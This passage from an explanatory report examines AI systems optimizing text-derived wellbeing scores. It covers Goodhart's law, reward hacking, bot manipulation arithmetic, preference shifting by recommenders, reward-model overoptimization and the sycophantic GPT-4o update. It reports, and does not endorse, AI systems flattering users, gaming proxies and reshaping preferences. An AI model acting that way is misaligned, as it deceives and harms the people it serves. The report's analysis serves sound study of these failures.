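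Averaging by person does not protect against someone who can create many convincing fake users. Suppose a county has 1,000 real users whose posts imply an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and someone adds accounts that write like people on step 9 of the ladder. Adding 93 of these accounts would raise the county's estimate by 0.17 steps, the standard deviation between US counties in Gallup's data. With the usual minimum of 30 tweets per account, that takes fewer than 2,800 tweets. If a detector caught 90% of the fake accounts, the manipulator could make up for it by creating about ten times as many.

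The accounts could raise the score even by posting complaints about a mortgage or a deadline, because a trained model may count such complaints as a sign of high welfare.

Weighting can make the manipulation easier, because fake accounts count for more in groups with few real users. The protection that Kjell and colleagues describe works only if bots look like average users, and a language model can write as a retired widow just as easily. Suppose that people over 65 are 20% of the county but only 50 of its 1,000 users, and that they too average step 7. Because the weights fix this group's share at 20%, adding 37 fake accounts that pose as pensioners on step 9 would raise the county's estimate by 0.17 steps. Without weights, the same increase took 93 fake accounts.

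A fixed list of users is a better defense, since accounts created later can't enter it. But it gives manipulators a reason to create accounts years ahead or rent existing ones. Clark and colleagues cite spammers who rented legitimate users' accounts and used the accounts' histories to disguise their activity.

The defenders' case remains strong for research on old tweets, because the bots of 2012 were crude and few people had any reason to manipulate a county's wellbeing estimate. A score that a government or an AI system acts on in 2026 is more vulnerable, because manipulation is cheaper and the rewards are larger.

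These defenses also don't address manipulation by real people. King and colleagues looked hard for signs of automation in the Zhanggong posts and concluded that humans had written them. Of the 498 Weibo accounts they traced through the emails, 296 appeared to be ordinary personal accounts, whose owners also posted about their children and favorite sports teams. Across the district, they identified 1,031 other accounts used almost entirely for government posts, about as many as the Twitter users in a typical county of the American study. A bot detector should not flag the officials who post from their personal accounts, and an average by person would count each of them once, just as it would count each resident of Easton and Weston.

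## What happens when a correlated score becomes a target

A text score can mislead a city even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a city lets an AI system test each candidate policy in a few neighborhoods and adopt the policies that raise the score most there. Whether residents benefit depends on how the system raises the score and how strongly it optimizes for it.

### Choosing among ordinary policies

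It helps to measure a policy's effects on the score and on welfare in standard units, where 0 is the average candidate policy and +1 is one standard deviation better. If the two effects are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, then

expected welfare = r × score

where r is the correlation between the two effects across policies. A policy that scores +3 has an expected welfare of 1.92 if r is .64, the best result for wellbeing across US counties, and 0.75 if r is .25, the result across countries.

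Even the weaker score is useful. Actual welfare varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so the chance that a policy scoring +3 is worse than the average candidate is about 0.6% when r is .64 and 22% when r is .25. Searching more policies also raises expected welfare, but with diminishing returns. The top score averages 2.5 among 100 policies, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. When r is .25, the expected welfare of those top-scoring policies is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2.

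Welfare falls short of the score because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to correct and recommends using Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying each score by its r before comparing policies, which matters when some trials are noisier than others. A policy that scored +3 in a tiny trial with an r of .25 has an expected welfare of 0.75. One that scored +2 in a large trial with an r of .64 has an expected welfare of 1.28 and is the better choice.

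A city that checks the correlation only among the policies it adopted may wrongly conclude that the score has stopped working. When the correlation is .64 across all policies, it is only about .22 among those scoring above +3, because their scores hardly differ. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this correlation shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, while expected welfare keeps rising, which they call *benign* Goodhart. It occurs even when the error depends on welfare, as long as the two are jointly normal and welfare varies more than the error.

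The formula applies only to policies like those used to measure r, and nobody has yet measured r across policies. The figures of .64 and .25 come from comparing places, so a city can't assume that either applies to its own decisions.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

The bell curve also matters because it makes very large errors almost impossible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as welfare plus an independent error. If the error is *light-tailed*, like a bell curve, expected welfare keeps rising as a system selects for higher scores, for as long as better policies exist. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, so that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, expected welfare eventually falls back to that of an average policy, unless welfare has similarly heavy tails.

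The table compares two scores that each have a correlation of .71 with welfare. In both, welfare follows a bell curve and the error has the same standard deviation as welfare. In the last column, positive and negative errors are equally likely, and the chance of an error above x standard deviations is 1/(2(1 + x)³). One policy in 2,000 therefore has an error above 9 standard deviations, compared with fewer than one in a billion billion if errors followed a bell curve.

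| Score | Expected welfare, bell-curve error | Expected welfare, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| +2 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| +3 | 2.12 | 1.04 |
| +5 | 3.54 | 0.54 |
| +10 | 7.07 | 0.27 |

The heavy-tailed score is the better guide at first, because most of its errors are smaller. But expected welfare starts to fall once the score reaches about +2, and a policy at +10 is barely better than average. With bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a combination of high welfare and good luck, while with heavy tails it most likely comes from one enormous error. For example, letting schoolchildren name the city's snowplows might prompt a week of delighted posts without affecting anybody's life much.

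Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for text scores across policies. Kwa and colleagues found apparently light tails in two models that score chatbot answers. Some wellbeing scores have a maximum, such as +1 for the Human Flourishing Geographic Index. A maximum limits the size of the error, but a policy could still reach the maximum score through error alone.

These results assume that the error is unrelated to welfare, which is unlikely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that grew into the 2024 paper, gives an example in which the score is noisy for policies within one standard deviation of average and exact for all others. Nearly all extreme scores belong to ordinary policies with large positive errors. As the score rises, expected welfare levels off at about one standard deviation, although it would keep rising if the score were equally noisy for every policy. Making a score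 more accurate for the best policies can therefore make it a worse target.

The error may also be larger where welfare is lower, for instance if residents become more sarcastic as things get worse and the software scores their sarcasm as praise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the score further is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form. Welfare averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and worse policies tend to have larger errors. In one version, expected welfare falls from about 0.14 for policies that score above 10 to less than 0.01 for those that score above 20.

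### Changing the text directly

So far the system has only chosen from a list, but a capable system could also design new policies, including some that mainly change what people write. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore separate selection from intervention. For example, people in richer US counties are more satisfied and also write differently. A policy that makes residents richer may change both their satisfaction and their writing, but one that pays them to write like rich people changes only the writing. The correlation across counties doesn't show whether a new policy would raise satisfaction or only change the text.

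The same problem occurs with chatbots. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), answers with more information tend to be both longer and better. A model trained to score answers may therefore learn to favor length, and choosing answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

How much a system intervenes on the text depends on what it costs. Let

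score = welfare + expression

where expression is how cheerfully people write, given how their lives are going. Suppose the city has $10 million, and that raising average welfare by 0.01 steps on the ladder costs $1 million, while raising expression by the same amount costs $50,000. Spending everything on welfare raises the score by 0.10. Spending everything on expression raises it by 2.00. Every dollar that the system moves from expression to welfare lowers the score, so it will spend nothing on welfare.

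A high correlation in the past doesn't prevent this, as with the blocked flu searches. If the correlation was .95, how people expressed themselves had varied little compared with their welfare, perhaps because nobody had paid to change it.

Constant costs are an extreme assumption. Usually each further gain costs more than the last, because the easiest improvements come first. Suppose costs rise with the square of the gain, and a given gain in welfare costs 20 times as much as the same gain in expression. The system gets the highest score when another dollar would raise either one by the same amount. Expression has then risen 20 times as much as welfare, and 1/21 of the budget, or about 5%, has gone to welfare. That 5% still buys residents 22% of the welfare gain that the whole budget could have bought, because the first improvements are the cheapest.

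In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that employees whose pay depends on only part of their work shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems. In its model, a system divides a fixed budget among several qualities, only some of which its evaluators measure. The system gives the unmeasured qualities too small a share, even if it partly shares its designers' aims. The theorem compares this division with the best possible one, so it doesn't show that residents would be better off without the system.

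Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as a system gets more tools, because tools can interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require at least 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A city that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of the required checks with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This assumes that many pairs interact and that no single check covers several of them.

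### Goods that the score omits

A system can also raise the score by improving people's lives in ways they post about, at the expense of everything else. The town that closed its home care service to improve its parks lost welfare this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this must eventually lower total utility, which here means total welfare. Their model makes these assumptions:

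- People care about several goods and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, so the system can't keep increasing one good forever without reducing another.
- The system's target includes only some of the goods, and the system pushes the target as high as it can go.
- Pushing any good far enough in either direction makes the situation either unaffordable or worse than any level of welfare one cares to name.
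- At least one omitted good can fall far enough to do serious damage.

Under these conditions, welfare ends up below any chosen level, no matter which goods the designers included in the score. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the fourth condition if each good contributes separately to welfare and to resource use, and every unit of a good uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content on a platform. Its designers care about four goods (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing) but include only the first two in the target. Total utility is the sum of the four levels, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same formulas can describe a city whose residents post about events and parks but never about home care or water pipes. Suppose the city has neglected events and parks,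 and that no good can fall below zero.

| Events and parks, each | Home care and pipes, each | Text score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the text score reaches 10, the system raises welfare, as the city wants. Events and parks are scarce at first, so improving them is worth the resources taken from home care and pipes. After that, the score keeps rising while welfare falls, and welfare ends lower than it started. An official who saw only the score could not tell when welfare had begun to fall.

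Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version of the first half. Small steps raise welfare if the target includes the goods that currently benefit people most per unit of resources, and if the system uses any resources it takes from omitted goods. The first condition is hard for a text score to meet, because people don't necessarily post most about what they most need.

A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that the model rules out policies that improve several goods at once, such as vaccination, which improves health and keeps people at work. The model does allow such gains while the city has unused resources, so the objection is about how soon those resources run out. A badly run city could raise its score for years without sacrificing anything.

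Designers could try to include everything that matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences a fixed target would need for a highly capable system to pursue it safely:

bits of information ≥ d / p

Here p is the greatest chance that such a system could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The other term, d, compares the average value the designers require with the value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal. If they require 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, d is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the target needs at least 2.3 billion bits. For comparison, 10,000 people answering one question on a scale from 0 to 10 supply at most about 35,000 bits.

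This bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but similar outcomes usually have similar value. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. The theorem also concerns a system that has thorough knowledge of its environment and can find the best possible plan, which is much more than a system needs to choose between two bus routes.

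### Learning from text that the system has changed

Once a system has acted, the posts it learns from partly result from its own decisions. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they have to fit it again. Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea in 2020 and defined a stable point at which predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

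Suppose a district would produce 100 complaints a month if the city did nothing. The system sends one repair crew for every two complaints it predicts, and each visit prevents one complaint. The number of complaints is then

complaints = 100 − prediction / 2

If the system predicts 100 complaints, it sends 50 crews, and 50 complaints remain. After learning from this, it predicts 50, sends only 25 crews and gets 75 complaints. Later predictions approach 66.7, where prediction and outcome agree. If each visit prevented three complaints, the predictions would never settle. The system would predict 100, get no complaints, predict 0, send no crews and get 100 complaints again.

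At 66.7 the predictions are perfectly accurate, but they don't show whether the district is better off. The figures would be the same if each crew, instead of repairing anything, persuaded one resident to stop complaining. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should respond to performative effects by staying continuously involved, not by searching for equilibrium. The example supports this, since someone would have to visit the district to learn which kind of equilibrium the city had reached.

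Sometimes no accurate prediction exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. The government imposes social distancing if forecasters put the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. The solution is to forecast the outcome of each possible decision, which here means many infections without distancing and few with it.

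The city's system could do the same by forecasting the text score separately for each policy. The forecasts would then no longer affect their own accuracy, but they would still predict the text score rather than welfare.

### Changing what residents want

A system that can influence what people write may also influence what they want. Recommendation systems choose the videos or posts that a platform shows. If developers train them to keep people engaged for a long time, the training can reward them for changing users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content is available, so changing a user's preferences can increase engagement later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

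In simulations, a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward a single point. Without its influence, they would have stayed fairly spread out and drifted the other way. A system that considered only the next choice had a weaker effect of the same kind. The researchers also measured how much users' engagement depended on preferences the system had caused. By this measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a system penalized for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the study shows that the incentive to shift preferences exists, but not how strongly real people would respond.

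Suppose the city's residents rate an evening at a choir 8 out of 10 and an evening of short videos 4, and choirs are much more expensive. A system that optimizes only next month's score would keep the choirs. One that optimizes the score over many years might close them and promote the videos, if it had learned that residents would eventually rate the videos 9. The score would fall at first but end up higher than before, and the city would spend less. Residents would then rate their evenings 9, even though the change was a drop from 8 to 4 by their original preferences.

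Neither result is obviously right. People often come to love things they didn't choose, and a hedonist would say residents are better off if they enjoy their evenings more. A desire theorist who rejects Parfit's daily drug would probably object that the system had created the desire because it was easy to satisfy. Better surveys can't settle this, because residents would honestly report that they were satisfied.

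### When a little optimization beats doing nothing

An imperfect score may still be worth using, because ignoring it also has drawbacks if the city then chooses its policies at random or never changes them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that when a system optimizes a proxy, performance on the true goal (here, welfare) commonly rises at first and falls only later. Marklund and colleagues, who warn about catastrophe, also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a target can contain, some target within that limit, optimized by some limited amount, does better than acting without information. But this doesn't guarantee that a city's existing text score is such a target.

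Whether welfare rises at first depends on which outputs the score misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same goal whose largest errors are equal in size. One proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, while the other makes its largest error on an output that is already common. The average true value of the outputs starts at 0.31.

As the number of samples grows, choosing the output that the first proxy scores highest raises the true value to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. With the second proxy, the true value falls from the start. A text score that overrates some rare stunt would do no harm for a while, but one that overrates something the city does every week, such as fireworks, would mislead the system immediately. The theory offers little general guidance on telling such proxies apart, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026)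 notes that researchers still understand little about what makes a proxy good.

A text score may also be a better target than a measure that agrees more closely with welfare but hardly varies. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) considers a system that repeats actions in proportion to how often they led to success. Its gain from using a proxy for success, compared with using the true measure, is

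relative gain = (relative variation of the proxy / relative variation of the true measure) × r

where relative variation is how much the success rate differs between actions, compared with its average. Suppose the true measure is whether residents are at least at step 5 on the ladder a year later, and nearly every policy achieves this about equally often. If success on the text score varies three times as much between policies and r is .64, using it produces 1.92 times the gain. This holds for one round of repeating actions that the city already takes.

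The clearest guarantee comes from work that defines r as the correlation under a *base policy*, meaning the mix of actions that people were already taking when they measured it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a system can safely improve on this mix if it doesn't depart from it too far. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a bound that covers the worst case for a given r:

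gain in welfare ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in the average score, and χ² measures how much the mix has changed. It equals the squared relative change in each action's frequency, averaged over the old mix.

Suppose the city has used ten policies equally often, with evenly spaced scores from −1.57 to +1.57, and r is .64. If the system uses only the top policy, g is 1.57 and χ² is 9, so the bound is −0.96. If the effects were jointly normal, the expected gain would be about 1.00, but without that assumption welfare could fall by nearly a full standard deviation.

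Now suppose the system changes the mix gently, using the top policy twice as often as before, dropping the bottom one and adjusting the others in proportion to their scores. The average score rises by only 0.638, but χ² is exactly 0.638², so the second term disappears and welfare rises by 0.64 × 0.638, or 0.41. Even with an r of .25, it would rise by 0.16. These results hold without assuming bell curves or light tails.

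The guarantee holds only if policies have the same effects when the city uses them more often, and it covers only policies the city already used. If the city had never paid for cheerful posts, the old frequency of that policy is zero and the formula gives no lower limit on welfare. A system can therefore make good use of a weak text score when it chooses among familiar policies, but the score offers no protection once the system invents new ones.

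## Systems that already act on signs of wellbeing

Nobody seems to have let an AI system choose policies to raise a population's wellbeing score, as measured from public posts. But companies already run systems that use people's words, clicks and ratings to decide what hundreds of millions of users read. Some of these systems have failed in ways that a welfare-optimizing system might too.

### Facebook's feed

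For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed to find out whether emotions spread through posts. Adam Kramer, whose earlier work had supported the company's happiness index, ran the experiment with two colleagues and described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For some users, the software hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others, some that contained a negative word. The share hidden ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

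The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows how these words' share of all words changed compared with the control groups, in percentage points.

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

A fall of 0.10 points means one fewer positive word per thousand words, or about every 25 posts. The largest effects were only 0.02 standard deviations when measured against differences between individual people, but they would be much larger measured against the variation in a whole country's average. With the invented standard deviations from the earlier example of Facebook's index, a platform could easily raise the index by 0.06/0.5 + 0.07/0.1, or 0.82, by hiding negative posts from everyone.

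Kramer and colleagues concluded that users' emotions had changed, but they did not ask anyone how they felt. The same LIWC word list determined which posts the software hid and whether the experiment had worked. In the later county study, the list's positive words were almost unrelated to individual users' life satisfaction. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying words, because hiding negative posts also made users write more positive ones. That rules out simple copying, but people may match the tone around them without feeling any different. For example, someone whose friends seem to have nothing to celebrate might keep quiet about a promotion.

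The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* because Facebook may not have obtained users' informed consent or let them opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US rules that require both.

Facebook's experiment resembles a welfare-optimizing system in its method, since software changed which posts people saw and then scored the text they wrote. But Facebook was testing a hypothesis, not trying to raise the scores, and it hid cheerful posts as well as gloomy ones.

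In January 2018, Facebook made a lasting change to how it ranked posts, favoring those it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research linking such interactions to wellbeing and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that the company had measured success in points, with one for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. A post that started a bitter argument could therefore score far higher than one that many people liked. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and some European political parties told the company that they had started posting more negative material because of it. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of political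 division.

Later research doesn't settle whether users became better or worse off. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Guess and colleagues gave consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platform and saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, while their political attitudes hardly changed. The study compared the chronological feed with the 2020 ranking, not the pre-2018 one, and focused on politics rather than wellbeing.

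The stated purpose of Facebook's 2018 ranking change was close to optimizing welfare. The company chose a proxy that research had linked to wellbeing and used it to rank posts for around two billion people. But the proxy was based on counts of reactions, not on mood inferred from text, and internal documents show that Facebook was also worried about falling engagement.

### Weddings and other high scores

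A language model can raise a sentiment score without affecting anyone, by writing the text itself. The online post *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. His team had trained a model to write text that another model would rate as positive, and accidentally trained it for too long. Whatever story it was given to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot moved there naturally, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

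The likely reason is that the rating model was weak and more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The wedding anecdote is secondhand, but OpenAI published samples from a similar failure. It had trained a model to write summaries that a second model, trained on people's judgments, would rate highly. After too much of this training, the summaries followed one odd template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and pleas for help at the end.

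Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then generated many answers to each question, chose the one that a small model rated highest, and checked how the large model rated it. On average, the results followed the formula

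true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small model, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write. If the system chooses the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the results for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
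| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. Among the small models, the larger ones and those with more training data could withstand more optimization. Training a system with reinforcement learning, instead of selecting among its answers, also produced a rise followed by a fall. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern with methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate rating model.

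These experiments resemble welfare optimization only in that a system strongly optimizes a learned score. The large model was itself a stand-in for human judges, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

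Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but the company had no release check for flattery and went with the users' ratings. Complaints started immediately after the full release. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

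This was a controlled comparison, which is better evidence than a correlation across counties. It showed that the new model caused people to rate responses more highly and come back more often. But the test used the same kind of signal as the training, so it could not show that the model had learned to earn approval by flattering people. A city that tested policies in a few neighborhoods and measured only the text score would have the same problem.

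OpenAI did not check the update against any separate measure of users' welfare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. A list of cases doesn't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway. The update also can't explain all of these cases, because OpenAI withdrew it after a few days, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the restored version too flattering as well.

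There was already some reason to doubt that frequent users were benefiting. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, but either way daily use is a poor proxy for welfare. Even so, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

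The update is the clearest example among these cases of automated optimization causing harm at scale. A learning algorithm adjusted a product partly to increase the approval of its users, whom OpenAI counted at 500 million a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the ratings were private and applied to single responses, and OpenAI did not present them as a measure of how people's lives were going.

Chatbot companies could also measure mood directly from what users type. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that people sound more positive over the course of conversations about coaching, counseling, companionship or personal relationships. The conversations may be helping, but someone who arrives with a problem and leaves with a polite "thanks, that's useful" will also sound more positive, even if the advice was bad. If a company trained its model to increase this measure, the model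 could probably do so easily by flattering users.

Anthropic has used conversations to find and reduce flattery. It sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000, each from a different user, and used a classifier to pick out those in which people asked for personal guidance. After Anthropic added training data on such guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 did when giving relationship advice. The company measured what its models wrote but did not measure how the relationships turned out, and it acknowledges that it is unclear how to measure good guidance.

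### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. The table lists these shares, and the last column converts them to numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of users |
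|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians review the guides, and analyzing a sample of real conversations.

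Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 500 in a million users are in danger, and that a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,450 people, or nearly 0.15%, when the true share is 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates. The estimates also miss people in distress who don't mention it to ChatGPT.

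OpenAI used this work to change how ChatGPT responds. The company estimates that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines on these topics. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings are an outside check on the responses, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

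OpenAI tried to improve the responses rather than lower the 0.15%. This matters because a model could lower that figure by being so cold that people stopped confiding in it. The same number of users would be in danger, but the company would know about fewer of them.

More recent work has also focused on how models respond. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use short notes about earlier warning signs when the same person started a new conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that this improved safe responses by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm, but gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress. The research organization Transluce tested 77 versions of models from several companies in over 50,000 simulated conversations. It found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious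 crisis, but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce is independent of the companies, but its tests could not measure effects on welfare because the users were simulated.

Anthropic has estimated how often its own chatbot might harm people's judgment. According to The Decoder, it found that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed without question that the user's partner was manipulative. The figure was one in 2,100 for distorting users' values and one in 6,000 for distorting their actions. These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers saw the conversations but not the users' lives.

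OpenAI's estimates are the closest thing to a text-based wellbeing score for a very large population. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* reports more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. But the estimates come from private conversations, cover only severe distress, and describe people who chose to talk to a chatbot.

### Responding to one person's words

Companies also run software that responds as soon as a user seems to be in danger. ChatGPT began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that follows safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Anthropic uses a small model to scan active conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, so that it can direct users to professional support. OpenAI added human review for teenagers whose parents have linked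 their accounts. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff then decide whether to alert the parents, according to Jackson's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (2025).

Detection, human review and parental alerts can each fail. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the volume. A year after the parental alerts began, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had not worked as promised.

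A person may not get help even when the software works as intended. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died after confiding in the chatbot. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. A company that counted recommendations as successes would have included this conversation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, says that people who intend to die need to reach a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

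These systems are less like a welfare optimizer because they respond to one person at a time instead of trying to raise average wellbeing. Their assessments are also easier to check in principle, since a trained person can contact the user and find out how they are.

### Mexico's official tweet index

Unlike the chatbot companies, Mexico's statistics office, INEGI, built a score for a whole country from public text and left people to decide what to do about it. INEGI's *The Mood of Twitterers in Mexico* (2018) describes how 9,330 people labeled 54,131 tweets, which were used to train software to classify hundreds of millions more as positive or negative. The score is the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones.

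The index responds quickly to events. On June 17, 2018, in the minute when Mexico scored against Germany in the World Cup, there were 1,141 positive and 346 negative tweets, for an index of 3.30. In the minute the match ended, there were 1,008 and 482, for an index of 2.09, although Mexico had just beaten the defending champions. One possible reason is that some fans celebrated with swearwords that the software took for anger. INEGI's presentation includes a tweet, with two swearwords, that compares being in love to driving a Ferrari at 240 kilometers an hour, which feels great although you know you could crash at any moment. A system that can only label a tweet positive or negative has to ignore either the pleasure or the sense of danger.

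Mexico's national statistics agency, INEGI, collected tweets because it wanted to produce indicators of subjective wellbeing, according to the Mexican news site SinEmbargo. After five years, Quintana Roo and Nayarit had the highest shares of positive tweets. Tourists may have raised Quintana Roo's score, since the state includes Cancún, but INEGI's website lets readers separate visitors from residents. INEGI's staff also examined which Mexicans were missing from the data. In *Caracterización del sesgo de selección en redes sociales en México*, Bustos y de la Tijera, Coronado Iruegas and colleagues propose using a national survey to measure how social media users differ from other Mexicans.

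The index still ranked Mexico's states in February 2022, when Tamaulipas came first and Aguascalientes last, according to TResearch's *Ánimo de los tuiteros en México* (2022). It measures something closer to this report's subject than any of the other cases do. But no software responds when the index falls, so we can't learn from its history how accurate such a score would remain if a system optimized for it.

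### Serving people or changing them

A system could also raise a welfare score by persuading people to see their lives differently. Recent experiments on political opinions and donations give some idea of how powerful such persuasion could be.

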